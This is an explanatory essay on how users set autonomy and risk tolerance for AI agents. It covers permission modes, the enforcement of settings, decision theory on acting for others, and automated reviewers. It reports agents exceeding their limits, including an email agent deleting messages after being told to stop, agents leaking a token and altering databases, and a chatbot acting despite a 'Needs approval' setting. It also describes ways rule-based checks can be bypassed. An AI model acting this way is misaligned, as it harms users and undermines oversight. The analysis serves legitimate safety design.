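# Letting users set their own risk tolerance for AI agents

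## What users set and how the setting is enforced

An AI agent is a language model that acts through software tools and takes some steps without a person's direct instruction. A plain chatbot only returns text, but an agent with access to an email account, a web browser or a payment card can send a message, fill in a form or buy an item. To do this, the model writes a structured request called a tool call, for example to send a certain email to a certain address. An ordinary program around the model receives the request and can either carry it out or ask the user first.

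Many products let users decide what an agent may do without asking. Any control for this is an autonomy setting, whether it is a single switch or a long list of rules. People disagree about how much of the decision, if any, should be left to users. The company that builds and offers the agent (the provider) often knows more than users do about how the agent fails, and some of the agent's mistakes affect people who had no part in choosing the setting.

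*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. Autonomy in this sense is separate from ability, since a very capable agent can be required to consult the user before every step, while an agent whose only tool is a calculator can run all day unsupervised. A user who switches from "always ask" to "never ask" therefore has fewer chances to catch the agent's mistakes, but doesn't make the agent any better at the task.

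### One request under three settings

Suppose a user types "sell my old keyboard online" to an agent with access to their photos, email and marketplace account. The agent has to look up what similar keyboards sell for, write and publish a listing, answer buyers, agree on a price and arrange the handover. Looking up prices only reads information. Publishing the listing, answering buyers and agreeing on a price all change something in the world, and product manuals often call such steps "write actions".

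If the user has chosen to be asked every time, each write action produces an approval prompt, a request to allow or refuse that action before it happens. The user reads the listing and clicks "allow", then does the same for the first reply to a buyer. A sale with several interested buyers could easily take a dozen clicks, and the agent can't post or reply while the user is asleep.

The user might instead write standing rules, marking classes of actions in advance as "allow", "ask" or "never". They could allow price searches and replies about the keyboard's condition, require the agent to ask before accepting any offer, and forbid it to give out their home address. The sale would then need perhaps two clicks. But the rules cover only what the user thought of. If a buyer proposes to collect the keyboard today and pay next week, no rule covers delayed payment, and the outcome depends on whether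 the program treats that message as an ordinary reply or as the acceptance of an offer.

Under "never ask", the agent publishes the listing, negotiates and agrees a price, and sends the buyer directions for collection. The user finds out afterwards. Sharing the user's address is a hazard in such sales. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) cites a Guardian report that Meta's personal agent Muse gave out a user's home address without permission and sent a buyer to the house.

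ChatGPT offers the same three choices, almost word for word, for the agents that companies set up for their staff. OpenAI's help page lists "Always ask" as the default for write actions. Depending on the app, the options may also include "Never ask" and a custom setting for particular actions.

Feng and colleagues divide the wider range into five user roles. An *operator* plans and does the work while the agent helps on demand. A *collaborator* shares the planning and work with the agent and can take over any step. A *consultant* gives preferences and direction to an agent that leads. An *approver* hears from the agent only when it meets a blocker, such as a missing password or a consequential action that needs a signature. An *observer* can only read the log and press an emergency stop. The keyboard seller with standing rules is an approver. The one who chose "ask every time" is harder to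 classify, because the roles also depend on who does the planning. Someone who clicks "allow" twelve times supervises the agent more than an approver would, but isn't an operator because the agent made the plan.

### The kinds of setting on offer

Coding agents, which write and run software on the user's own computer, have the most elaborate menus. Their main control is the permission mode, an autonomy setting that applies to a whole session. The table gives the modes of Claude Code, as Anthropic's documentation describes them, and those of OpenAI's Codex, from OpenAI's *权限* ("Permissions") and from a plain-language account of the same modes in the ChatGPT desktop app, TechFinitive's *Should you hand control of your computer to ChatGPT Work?*

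| Mode | What runs without a prompt | What happens to the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code: manual | Reading files in the project folder, read-only commands | The user answers a prompt |
| Claude Code: accept edits | The same, plus file edits and common file commands in the project folder | The user answers a prompt |
| Claude Code: plan | Research and a written proposal | Edits normally wait until the user approves the plan |
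| Claude Code: auto | Reading, and most edits in the project folder | A second model allows or blocks most of it |
| Claude Code: don't ask | Reading, and actions the user approved in advance | The program refuses |
| Claude Code: bypass permissions | Nearly everything | A few actions, such as deleting the home folder, still bring a prompt or a refusal |
| Codex: ask for approval | Reading and editing in the workspace, routine local commands | The user answers a prompt |
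| Codex: auto-review | The same | A second model decides |
| Codex: full access | Edits to any file, commands with network access | Nothing is left to review |

In the two automatic modes, a second model reviews tool calls and allows or blocks them in place of the user. The bypass modes, "bypass permissions" and "full access", remove the prompts without adding a reviewer. Anthropic advises users to run its version only in isolated environments. The first time someone turns it on in an interactive session, a dialog has them accept responsibility for what follows. "Don't ask" makes the program refuse whatever it would otherwise have asked about, though a newcomer could read the name as permission to go ahead with everything.

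Users who never change the default may grant quite different amounts of autonomy depending on which company's agent they use. Recent versions of Claude Code start interactive terminal sessions in auto mode on every plan, unless the user or their organisation has chosen otherwise. OpenAI recommends "ask for approval" for most tasks, and in its desktop app the other two modes don't appear in the menu until the user enables them.

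Users can also set standing rules in addition to choosing a mode. In Claude Code, a user can attach allow, ask and deny rules to particular tools or commands. Deny rules apply in every mode, including bypass, although an add-on the user has installed can still approve some of the calls they would block. The French company Mistral lets users of its Work agent set permissions for each function of each connected app. According to Mistral's *Safety and approvals*, choosing "Always allow" in a prompt authorises one function for the current session. In ChatGPT, an "Always allow" approval can last longer. According to OpenAI's help page for connected apps, it lets supported future actions run without repeated prompts for eligible personal accounts, though a saved approval does not override OpenAI's safety protections.

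An approval threshold is the level of cost, risk or severity above which the agent must ask for approval. ChatGPT's connected apps have one called "Allow low-risk actions". A user who selects it approves the current action and later low-risk actions on the same account, though riskier ones may still need confirmation. OpenAI's software, not the user, classifies actions as low-risk.

Spending caps are thresholds in money, such as "ask me above $50". The agent's software can enforce a cap, or the payment system can, through a spending mandate. OpenAI is stricter with its personal agents, called Dots, which run continuously and work across the apps a user connects. The user must approve every purchase they make. *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026) reported in November that the user reviews the items and the total, picks a card and confirms with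 a security check such as a face or fingerprint scan. In December, OpenAI extended Wallet to US subscribers on its cheaper Plus plan, according to *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026). Per-purchase approval may be temporary, since Steele also reports that OpenAI wants the agents to have more control eventually.

Users have a broader and vaguer choice over everything else a dot does. OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* tells users that they choose what the dot can do on its own and can pause it at any time. The company's safety page, *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), adds "Custom Rules" for the user's preferences and a separate check before the dot acts. In one example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot notices, without being asked, that a television the user bought has dropped in price by $300, and looks up the shop's price-match policy.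 It then asks for the user's approval before starting a refund request, the point at which it would deal with someone else in the user's name.

Users can set some limits only by writing them into a request, not by choosing them from a menu. xAI's *Approvals, security, and privacy*, the guide to its Grok Bot, advises users to do this. In its example, the bot may draft a change to an advertising budget but may not alter the campaign or message the agency. A limit written this way reads like a standing rule, but whether it works like one depends on how the system handles that sentence after the user sends it.

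### From a choice to an enforced rule

Michael and Roesner split the path from a user's wish to the agent's behaviour into specification, derivation and enforcement. First, the user specifies what they want by clicking an option, writing a sentence or, in a few research systems, writing code. The software then derives an internal policy from this specification. Finally, an enforcement mechanism must compare each tool call with that policy while the agent works.

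When users choose from a fixed menu, each option can be translated exactly into enforceable settings. According to OpenAI's documentation, choosing "ask for approval" in Codex sets the sandbox to the workspace, the approval policy to "on request", and the reviewer to "user". The sandbox limits which files and networks a command can reach, the approval policy determines when the program asks, and the reviewer setting determines who answers. An instruction such as "don't give my address to anyone who seems odd" has no exact translation. A model must either turn it into a rule, which may be wrong, or keep it as a sentence and interpret it afresh each time. In several of the research systems in Michael and Roesner's survey, users give no explicit rules, and a model predicts the policy from the request and its context.

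Fixed code can enforce the user's setting. The program checks each tool call against a list and returns the same answer every time, whatever the model has read or concluded. Claude Code also runs its checks in a fixed order. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, the program applies the permission mode before the user's allow rules, and in manual mode a call that reaches the permission mode step goes on to the allow rules. The weakness of fixed code is that it matches text literally. Anthropic's rules match commands as the agent writes them, and the company warns that in one configuration the agent can run commands in forms that the rules do not match. For the keyboard seller, a filter that blocks messages containing their street address would let through "the blue house opposite the station".

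An automated reviewer might well catch the blue house, because it judges what a message means. But it can judge wrongly, and it may judge the same message differently on another day. In Claude Code's auto mode, a user can type "don't push", meaning that the agent should not upload its changes, and the reviewer will treat that as a reason to block the upload. The program does not store the instruction as a rule, so the reviewer rereads it in the conversation at every check. When a long conversation fills the model's memory, the software condenses the older parts, and the instruction can disappear. Anthropic advises anyone who wants a hard guarantee to add a deny rule.

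The weakest way to enforce a setting is to ask the agent to comply and check nothing. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI at Meta, had an agent called OpenClaw running on her email. Lambert (2026), in *Ensuring proper AI security controls*, recounts that it began deleting her messages en masse even after she had explicitly told it to stop. Lambert attributes the failure to placing the control inside the agent it was meant to restrain. The model weighs an instruction in a prompt against everything it learned in training, and the instruction can drop out when the conversation is condensed or carry less weight when a later remark seems to contradict it. Lambert's account is brief and second-hand and does not settle which of these happened to Yue, but the remedy is the same in each case. The program around the model can hold every deletion until the user clicks to approve it, which works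 however the model interprets the instruction.

The check also has to come before the action, because a user who relies on watching the agent and stepping in has to be faster than the software. Mistral tells users of Work that its stop button is not guaranteed to work, and that they should treat any action that has already reached an outside system as done.

### When the label and the behaviour differ

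Michael and Roesner examined how well existing designs manage all this. From 30 papers and proposals, they kept the 21 that described a concrete system for users' own permissions, and sorted them by how each handles specification, derivation and enforcement. Three aims recurred. Twelve of the systems are designed to spare users the work of writing rules, eleven ground their rules in a formal method, and twelve enforce their rules without relying on a model's judgement. No system fully achieves all three aims. None has a proof that its enforcement code is correct, and only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission after granting it.

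The two researchers tested five commercial agents between late May and early June 2026: the Claude chatbot, Claude Cowork (Anthropic's desktop agent), ChatGPT's chat mode, ChatGPT's agent mode and Codex. They granted a few permissions on clean accounts, such as access to a Gmail account or a folder, and gave each agent tasks under each available setting. They then revoked the permissions and tried again.

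The Claude chatbot offered three settings for each action: "Always allow", "Blocked" and "Needs approval". When the researchers selected "Needs approval" for creating an email draft, Claude created the draft without asking. The browser log showed that the program had marked the request as requiring no approval. When asked why, the chatbot replied that it had inferred permission from the researchers' prompt. This reply is weak evidence about the cause, and the log entry is more reliable. The researchers reproduced the behaviour at least three times across June and July before reporting it to Anthropic. An unsent draft does little harm, but users who wanted to be asked had no other setting that promised this. They could only always allow the action or block it.

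Once a user had let Claude Cowork read or delete files in a folder, the researchers found no way to revoke that access within the app. Starting a new task opened a session without the permission, but the old session stayed in the history and kept its access if the user reopened it, contrary to the app's warning. As far as the researchers could determine, users could permanently remove the access only through the operating system's controls, where available, or by uninstalling the app.

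ChatGPT was too restrictive in one mode and too permissive in the other. Its chat mode required approval for every action that a permission covered, and users could not approve anything in advance. Its agent mode, which worked through a remote browser, had no permission settings and opened Gmail freely, although the chat mode needed permission to do so. OpenAI's help page for agent mode does list confirmations for high-impact actions and a "watch mode" that requires supervision on certain sites. These protect users, but OpenAI decides when they apply, so they are not user settings. Codex did better. Its reviewer was off by default and easy to switch off again, but it applied to every tool in the session or to none.

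Five agents from two companies is a small sample, and because the products are closed, the researchers had to infer their inner workings from behaviour. The products also change quickly. For example, ChatGPT's connected apps now have the saved approvals that chat mode lacked in June. The survey's method remains useful because users who see "Needs approval" on a menu can only check what it does as the researchers did, by selecting it and observing the agent's behaviour.

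### When asking is worth the interruption

Even a setting that works exactly as labelled leaves the user to decide where to put it. The simplest version of that decision assumes a perfectly attentive user, who reads every prompt, recognises every harmful action and refuses it. Let *p* be the chance that the action is harmful, *L* the loss if it is, and *c* the cost of the interruption. If the agent acts without asking, the user loses *p* × *L* on average. If it asks, the user pays *c* every time and loses nothing more. The agent should therefore ask when

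*p* × *L* > *c*.

In a hypothetical case, an action has a 1% chance of causing a $500 loss, and asking the user first costs $0.50 in time and attention. Acting without asking costs 0.01 × $500 = $5 on average, ten times the cost of the prompt, so the agent should ask. The two costs are equal when the probability of harm, *p*, is $0.50 / $500, or one in a thousand. Below that, the prompt costs more than it saves.

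Holding *p* at 1% and solving for the loss gives a break-even point of $0.50 / 0.01 = $50. The rule then becomes a spending cap, under which the agent buys anything cheaper than $50 and asks about the rest. But a cap accounts only for *L* and ignores *p*. If the seller is unfamiliar and the chance of a bad purchase is 20%, the break-even loss drops to $2.50, and a $50 cap lets through many purchases the agent should have asked about.

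The rule so far treats a 1% chance of losing $500 as exactly as bad as losing $5 for certain. Many people don't feel that way. Their risk tolerance is how much chance of loss they will accept for a given gain, which is separate from how likely they think the loss is. Suppose a purchase carries a 1% chance of losing $40. The average loss is $0.40, less than the $0.50 cost of interrupting the user, so under the rule, the agent goes ahead. The agent should still ask a cautious user who accepts these numbers but would pay $0.60 to avoid the risk.

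Suppose a user turns the prompts off for actions that could cost $500 because they believe the chance of harm is 0.05%. They would then expect an average loss of $0.25 per action, too little to justify the prompts. If the true chance is 1%, the average loss is $5, and the user has made a mistake that better information could correct. Another user may know that the chance is 1% and turn the prompts off anyway, because they are rarely free to answer and would rather accept an average loss of $5 than be interrupted. Both users have chosen "never ask", so a provider that sees only their settings can't tell which of them would want to know the true chance.

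## The case for following each user's own risk tolerance

On one view of who should control AI agents, an agent should take the risks its user would take and ask for confirmation when its user would want it to. A user who knows the odds and still turns off confirmation prompts has made a decision about their own money, and on this view that is enough reason for the agent to follow it.

One reason to follow users' own risk tolerance is that they know their circumstances better than the agent does. Losing $500 could be a nuisance or could leave someone without the month's rent, and the agent often can't tell which. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026) points out that language models that make purchases for people have to infer those people's preferences from prompts, past behaviour and any available demographic information. A user who lowers the spending cap to $20 the week before the rent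 is due gives the agent information it might not otherwise have been able to get.

The rest of the case would hold even if the agent knew everything about its user's finances. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) describes two diners, Nate and Kate, who both think dinner at a popular new restaurant would be more than twice as good as dinner at a mediocre one. They both think they have a 50% chance of getting a table at the new restaurant, and they know the mediocre one takes reservations. Nate tries the new restaurant, while Kate books a table at the mediocre one. An assistant that knew only the odds and how they rate the restaurants could not tell which option each of them would prefer. It would also need to know how much weight each gives to the bad outcome compared with the good one.

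### Three views of deciding for another person

Doctors, trustees and relatives faced this problem long before AI agents did. The philosopher Johanna Thoma, in *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022), sets it out with a choice between two medical treatments. One costs the patient two years of life for certain. The other carries a 10% chance of costing eighteen years and otherwise costs nothing. The second loses slightly less on average (1.8 years), but a patient could sensibly pick either. Suppose now that someone else has to choose, and that this person agrees with the patient about the odds and about the value of each year. Thoma distinguishes three views of what they should do:

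- **Permissive:** they may apply any reasonable attitude to risk, including their own.
- **Required:** they must apply one particular attitude, such as strict neutrality, whatever they or the patient would prefer.
- **Deferential:** they should apply the patient's attitude, or their best guess at it after reasonable efforts to find out.

Thoma finds none of the existing arguments for these views conclusive. How people ordinarily choose for others doesn't settle the question either. She cites a meta-analysis by Polman and Wu, which found that what people choose for others bears little relation to what they predict those others would choose. But she thinks the duty to defer may well be stronger when someone takes over a choice that the other person would normally make, perhaps with instructions, than when an official sets policy for strangers. An agent selling its user's keyboard is taking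 over a choice the user would normally make.

Clatterbuck and colleagues propose a design based on the deferential view, which they call the proxy agent. It represents its user, much as an estate executor or a press representative does, and its developers calibrate it to that user's attitude to risk. Their alternative is an off-the-shelf tool, whose attitude to risk the developer sets or tightly constrains. Proxies fit best where other people treat the agent's actions as the user's own. If an assistant sends emails in someone's name and is far bolder or more timid than that person, it represents them badly even when every message achieves its purpose. A well-calibrated proxy is also easier to predict, because users can ask themselves what they would have done.

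An agent on its default settings won't match each user's risk tolerance. Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, gave six models and 100 people the same three tasks: steering a drone through wind, triaging patients and dividing up an investment portfolio. They measured how bold each person's and model's decisions were at a given level of perceived danger. The people ranged from strongly cautious to strongly aggressive, while the models clustered near the human average. A very cautious user and a very bold one who use the same model will both get decisions of roughly average boldness.

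Telling a model that it is choosing for a person helps only sometimes. In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered nine models a choice between a sure number of tokens and an even-odds gamble worth ten tokens on average. When the models had to estimate a human's preferences and choose for that person, four did not meaningfully change their choices, and the other five became more cautious. Kimi K3, for example, valued the gamble at about 9.6 sure tokens for itself and 7.8 for a person. But an agent cannot infer its own user's risk tolerance from a belief that people in general are cautious.

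Developers could try to train a model to match each user's risk tolerance. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) describes a method that surveys the user, fits a mathematical description of the user's preferences, generates choices from it and trains the model to make the same ones. *PSG-Agent* (2025) applies a similar idea to safety checks, scoring each action against a profile of the user, on the grounds that the same behaviour can be harmless for one person and unsafe for another. Autonomy settings are much cruder than either method, and they mostly control when the agent asks the user, not how it chooses when acting without asking. Their advantage is that users can see and change them.

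### Why caution is not an arithmetic error

All this assumes that Kate is entitled to be cautious. A provider might object that she turned down the better bet, and that a good agent would correct her.

The standard theory of rational choice is expected utility. A utility is a number for how much a person values an outcome. To evaluate an action, one multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability *p* and adds up the results:

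EU = *p*₁ × *u*₁ + *p*₂ × *u*₂ + …

The rational choice is the action with the highest total. This rule allows some caution about money, since losing $500 may hurt a person with $600 in the bank far more than ten times as much as losing $50. But it can't account for Thoma's patient, who values every year of life equally and still prefers the certain loss. In *On Risk and Rationality*, Armendt also cites a theorem by the economist Matthew Rabin, which strongly suggests that the diminishing value of money cannot fully explain ordinary levels of caution. If it explained why people refuse small gambles, it would also imply that they are absurdly timid about large ones.

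The philosopher Lara Buchak proposes a theory with a third ingredient, the person's attitude to risk. Buchak (2017), in *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, calls it risk-weighted expected utility. The calculation starts from the worst outcome, since the person will get at least that. It then adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function *r* of the probability of doing at least that well. With only two possible outcomes, and *p* as the probability of the better one, the formula is:

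REU = *u*(worse) + *r*(*p*) × [*u*(better) − *u*(worse)]

If *r*(*p*) = *p*, this is ordinary expected utility. If *r*(*p*) = *p*², an uncertain improvement is weighted by less than its probability, and the person is cautious. A square root has the opposite effect. In Buchak's example, someone can take a dull, stable job with a utility of 4 or join a start-up with an expected utility of 4.01. With the squared function, the start-up is worth 3.10, so the cautious person takes the dull job. With the square root, it is worth 4.88.

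Now return to the buyer who wants to collect the keyboard today and pay next week. Suppose the keyboard is worth $500, the chance that the buyer never pays is 1%, and the seller values each dollar equally. The worse outcome is −$500 and the better one is $0, with a probability of 0.99. For a seller with the squared function, the risk comes to

−500 + 0.99² × 500 = −500 + 490.05 = −$9.95.

A risk-neutral seller would value the same risk at −$5. Both sellers would want the agent to ask here if a prompt costs $0.50, but they would set different approval thresholds. The table shows these thresholds, again for a perfectly attentive user.

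| Attitude | Weight of a 1% chance of losing $500 | Chance of a $500 loss at which to start asking | Loss at which to start asking, if the chance is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold, *r*(*p*) = √*p* | $2.51 | 1 in 500 | About $100 |
| Neutral, *r*(*p*) = *p* | $5.00 | 1 in 1,000 | $50 |
| Cautious, *r*(*p*) = *p*² | $9.95 | 1 in 2,000 | About $25 |

The three users agree about the odds, the money involved and how burdensome an interruption is. Their spending caps still differ by a factor of four, though none of them has made a mistake for the provider to correct.

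Defenders of expected utility reply that only the risk-neutral user is fully rational. They argue that other users break plausible axioms of choice, can end up accepting a sure loss, or do worse in the long run. Buchak rejects these arguments and adds that anyone pursuing goals under uncertainty must decide how much an unlikely benefit should count, and weighting it exactly by its probability is one way to decide.

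The best-known evidence for Buchak's view is a puzzle from the economist Maurice Allais. Offered $1 million for certain, or a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing, most people take the certain million. Offered an 11% chance of $1 million or a 10% chance of $5 million, most take the chance of $5 million. Both pairs involve the same trade, an 11% chance of $1 million for a 10% chance of $5 million, so maximizing expected utility can't justify both choices, whatever utilities the sums have, but Buchak's formula can. If $5 million is worth twice as much as $1 million, the squared function values the first pair at 1 and 0.99 and the second at 0.012 and 0.02, which matches what most people choose.

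The case for deferring to users requires only that an informed person can prefer the safer option without making an error, and most people would accept this about the two treatments. This claim is weaker than Buchak's, so the case doesn't require her to be right in every detail.

### How far people differ

One well-chosen default would serve everyone if nearly all people were equally cautious. To measure how much people differ, Holt and Laury (2002), in *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, gave 212 participants, most of them students, a list of ten choices. In each row, option A paid either $2.00 or $1.60 and option B paid either $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the higher prize rose from 10% in the first row to 100% in the last. Someone who always chooses the higher average payoff picks A in the first four rows and B after that, while a cautious person stays with A for longer. The experimenters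 then picked one row at random and played it for money.

At these stakes, 66% of participants were cautious, 26% were neutral and 8% preferred risk. When Holt and Laury multiplied the prizes by twenty and paid them in cash, the proportions were 81%, 13% and 6%. The cautious participants also varied widely. At the higher stakes, 19% of all participants were only slightly cautious, while 6% were so cautious that Holt and Laury labelled them "stay in bed". With prizes ninety times the original, six of 18 people avoided any chance of the lowest prize, choosing option B only when it was certain to pay $346.50.

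A risk-neutral default would have suited about one person in four at the low stakes and one in eight at the higher ones. A moderately cautious default would do better, but it would still frustrate the bold minority and worry the most cautious people. A single personal setting may not be enough either. Of the 150 people who faced the twentyfold cash prizes, 84 became more cautious than they had been with small prizes, and only 20 became less cautious. A user might reasonably want one rule for $5 purchases and a stricter one for $500 purchases.

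The experiment also offers some evidence against the idea that people are cautious because they miscalculate. In the first sessions, 17% of the participants were business school faculty and a third were MBA students, who should be able to work out an average. Holt and Laury found that belonging to either group had no significant effect on caution, although with about 30 faculty members they could have missed a modest one.

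### Paternalism and the lucky adviser

Suppose a provider knows that a user is cautious but makes the agent bolder anyway, because bolder agents get better results. Clatterbuck and colleagues cite the philosopher Gerald Dworkin's influential account of paternalism, on which a person acts paternalistically by interfering with someone else's ability to set and pursue their own ends, without that person's consent and for their benefit. The provider's decision fits this description, and so does overriding a bold user with extra prompts for their own good. Clatterbuck and colleagues accept that an emergency could justify interference, but whoever interferes needs a reason strong enough to outweigh the user's autonomy.

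In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* (2022), Thoma adds that imposing a choice on someone is paternalistic only if the choice was theirs to make. How much to pay for one's own keyboard is clearly such a choice. She also describes an argument from political neutrality, which holds that where reasonable people disagree, companies and governments can avoid taking sides by letting each person decide within their own sphere. She thinks people who accept this argument for personal ethics settings in self-driving cars should accept personal risk settings too.

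The argument is harder to apply if attitudes to risk are only a means to an end. Two travellers might hate waiting at airports equally and hate missing flights equally, yet one arrives three hours early and the other one hour early. They may have different strategies for getting the same things, or the earlier traveller may also dislike the risk itself, and would have a worse morning arriving late even if they still caught the flight. Buchak takes the first view, while other decision theorists, including Stefánsson and Bradley, take the second.

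Clatterbuck and colleagues test the two views on the case of a financial adviser who stakes a cautious client's retirement savings on a reckless bet. The bet pays off, and the client ends up with slightly more than a safe investment would have earned. If caution is only a means to money, the client seems to have lost nothing. But if the client also cares about not being exposed to such risks, the adviser has made them worse off in that respect despite the profit.

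Buchak's theory is awkward for the deferential view. It gives perhaps the clearest account of why cautious people aren't making a mistake, but she interprets their caution as a means to their ends, and an agent with a different reasonable attitude to risk would still be pursuing those ends. Thoma compares a merely instrumental attitude to a shopper's habit of always taking the left of two identical lettuces. Someone choosing for the shopper wouldn't disrespect them by taking the one on the right. Thoma considers the reply that attitudes to risk are part of a person's character and so deserve more respect than the shopper's habit, but she isn't convinced, because a cautious person might be happy to have someone more daring act for them.

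An autonomy setting, unlike a psychological profile, records how the user wants the agent to behave, which may differ from how the user behaves. A cautious person who wants a daring agent can choose a permissive mode, and one who wants an equally cautious agent can choose a strict one. Once the user has given an instruction, the agent has a reason to follow it whichever theory of risk attitudes is right. If the client had told the adviser never to put more than a tenth of the savings into one company, the reckless bet would have broken that instruction even though it made a profit. Clatterbuck and colleagues themselves distinguish whether the client has lost anything of value from whether the adviser has wronged the client.

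### When caution is expensive in the long run

The most serious objection to deference also comes from retirement savings. Clatterbuck and colleagues reproduce a hypothetical comparison from the broker Charles Schwab. From 1970 to 2014, $10,000 would have grown to $389,519 in a conservative portfolio with 30% in shares, and to $892,028 in an aggressive one with 80% in shares. A saver who fears each year's losses may choose the conservative portfolio and retire with less than half as much. An adviser who defers to this short-term caution defeats the saver's long-term aim of a comfortable retirement.

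Thoma shows that the problem is general. A rescue centre can save one person for certain or take a 50% chance of saving three. Choosing the certain rescue seems reasonable in a single case. Across 100 independent cases, however, always taking the gamble saves 150 people on average, with less than a 0.5% chance of saving fewer than the 100 saved by the safe policy.

AI agents make many small decisions, so the objection applies to them directly. Suppose each action has a 1% chance of losing $40 and each prompt costs $0.50. A user with the squared risk function counts each risk as about $0.80, so they want a prompt every time. Over 10,000 actions, the prompts cost $5,000. Without them, the user would lose $4,000 on average. If the losses are independent, they would exceed $5,000 less than 1% of the time, so the cautious user is almost certain to end up worse off with the prompts.

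The best reply is that the user's attitude to risk is reasonable, but they should apply it to the whole series of actions rather than to each action separately. If they apply the same squared function to the total loss over all 10,000 actions, that loss counts as about $4,200, which is less than the cost of the prompts, so the same cautious person would turn the prompts off. A provider can respect that attitude and still avoid the waste by showing what a setting is likely to cost over a year. Standing rules suit this well, because a rule for a class of actions is already a decision about the whole series.

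The saver deserves the same treatment. Clatterbuck and colleagues note that a client can be cautious both about this year's losses and about having too little at retirement, so the adviser must choose which attitude to follow. A deferential adviser would show the client the consequences of each and ask which to follow. Some clients would still pick the conservative portfolio, and they might have good reason to, especially if they may need the money in a bad year, since its largest loss was 14.0%, against 44.4% for the aggressive one.

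Repetition also helps less than the examples suggest. It evens out losses that are small, frequent and independent, but most people sell a house or resign from a job only a few times. Losses may not be independent either, because a flawed agent may make the same mistake in hundreds of transactions. A provider with a million users can expect steady totals, but a user who loses $500 gets none of what the others saved. In *How Should Artificial Agents Make Risky Choices on Our Behalf* (2021), Thoma doesn't always favor the repeated view and writes that the right perspective may vary with context.

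### What has to be true of the user and the risk

Thoma's argument about choosing for others starts from a case where the decision-maker knows the other person's attitude to risk and both agree on the odds. A menu of permission modes doesn't guarantee either condition. If a user turns off permission prompts because they underestimate the chance of harm, following that setting may not give them what they want.

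Even well-informed users may not know in advance how they will feel about a large loss. When Holt and Laury multiplied the prizes but told participants that they would not be paid, their choices hardly changed, but they did change when the money was real. Of the 93 people who made both kinds of choice at twenty times the original prizes, 44 were more cautious with real cash and only seven were less so. Someone choosing a permission mode on the first day is in much the same position as the participants with imaginary prizes. Other ways of measuring risk attitudes are also unreliable, and when a person's attitude is unknown, Buchak uses a separate principle that favours caution. The deferential view applies only if the setting expresses a preference that the user would stand by after seeing the likely losses.

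The risk must also be the user's own. Clatterbuck and colleagues give the example of a driver who likes to go 30 miles an hour over the speed limit. A self-driving car that copied this driver would be unacceptable because it would endanger other people on the road. The keyboard sale raises a milder version of the same problem. If the agent publishes a listing that says a broken keyboard works, the buyer loses money, and the seller's willingness to take risks doesn't entitle the agent to risk the buyer's money.

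## The case for letting the provider and an automated reviewer decide

Someone who asks an agent to sell a keyboard probably doesn't want to approve every reply to every buyer. People who use coding agents face far more of these decisions. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), developers who use approval prompts have to make dozens or hundreds of important security decisions a day, often in the middle of other work. The main view opposed to deferring to users is that the provider should make most of these decisions, because it can make them better and few users want to make them at all.

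A provider can study how agents fail across many users' sessions, while a user learns mostly from their own. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post from March 2026, gives examples from the company's internal incident log. Agents had deleted shared copies of code after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster, and tried to alter a live database. A user who had never seen these failures would have little reason to write a standing rule against them. A provider can also test a safeguard on a thousand dangerous actions before releasing it.

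OpenAI's *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) adds that frequent prompts can make users less safe. It describes frustrated users who switch to full access, write standing rules so broad that they cover almost any command, or approve commands they don't understand. If users respond this way, the alternative to an automated reviewer is often no review at all, and the reviewer should be compared with that rather than with a careful human.

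### Experts set the risk and publish the record

Clatterbuck and colleagues describe a general version of this view, the "off-the-shelf tool," which they contrast with the proxy agent. Experts study which strategies work and build one tool, or a small range of tools, with fixed attitudes to risk. Users control the risk by choosing among the tools, and they know what to expect because the developer publishes each tool's track record.

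American workplace retirement plans already work this way. Savers choose from a short menu of funds, and the experts who compile it leave out the extremes. None of the three Schwab portfolios is all shares or all bonds. For funds without a fixed return, US rules require the plans to show one-, five- and ten-year returns next to a suitable market index, in a format that makes the options easy to compare. For a travel agent that books flights, Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest publishing the share of flights missed, the average time spent in airports and the spread of prices paid. A cautious traveller could then pick the version that rarely misses flights, without answering a questionnaire about gambles. Developers would struggle to publish such a record for proxy agents, because each agent would behave differently.

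The tool may take more or less risk than the user would, but this matters less if attitudes to risk are only a means to an end. Defenders of letting the provider and an automated reviewer decide can add that a user who could predict which steps would work arguably wouldn't need a sophisticated assistant. Their case is stronger for an agent that fixes software than for one that writes emails in its user's name.

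Clatterbuck and colleagues also argue that developers owe users a duty of care, as makers of food and bicycle helmets do. Developers are negligent if they never find out how their agents fail, and reckless if they know and take too few precautions. This strengthens the case for automated review, because showing users another prompt is a weak precaution if the provider knows they approve nearly all of them.

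### How auto mode reviews an action

According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, each tool call in Claude Code's auto mode goes through these steps until one of them settles it:

1. The program applies the user's allow, ask and deny rules, which settle most of the calls they match.
2. Calls that only read information go ahead, as do edits to files in the project folder. Protected files, such as the agent's own configuration, are an exception.
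3. Everything else goes to the automated reviewer, which is Claude Sonnet 5 by default.

When the user enters auto mode, the program suspends their broadest allow rules, and it restores them when the user leaves. A rule that allows every command beginning with "python", for example, would let the agent do almost anything without the reviewer seeing the command. Narrow rules, such as one that allows a single test command, stay in force. Anthropic admits that its list of rules to suspend will inevitably be incomplete.

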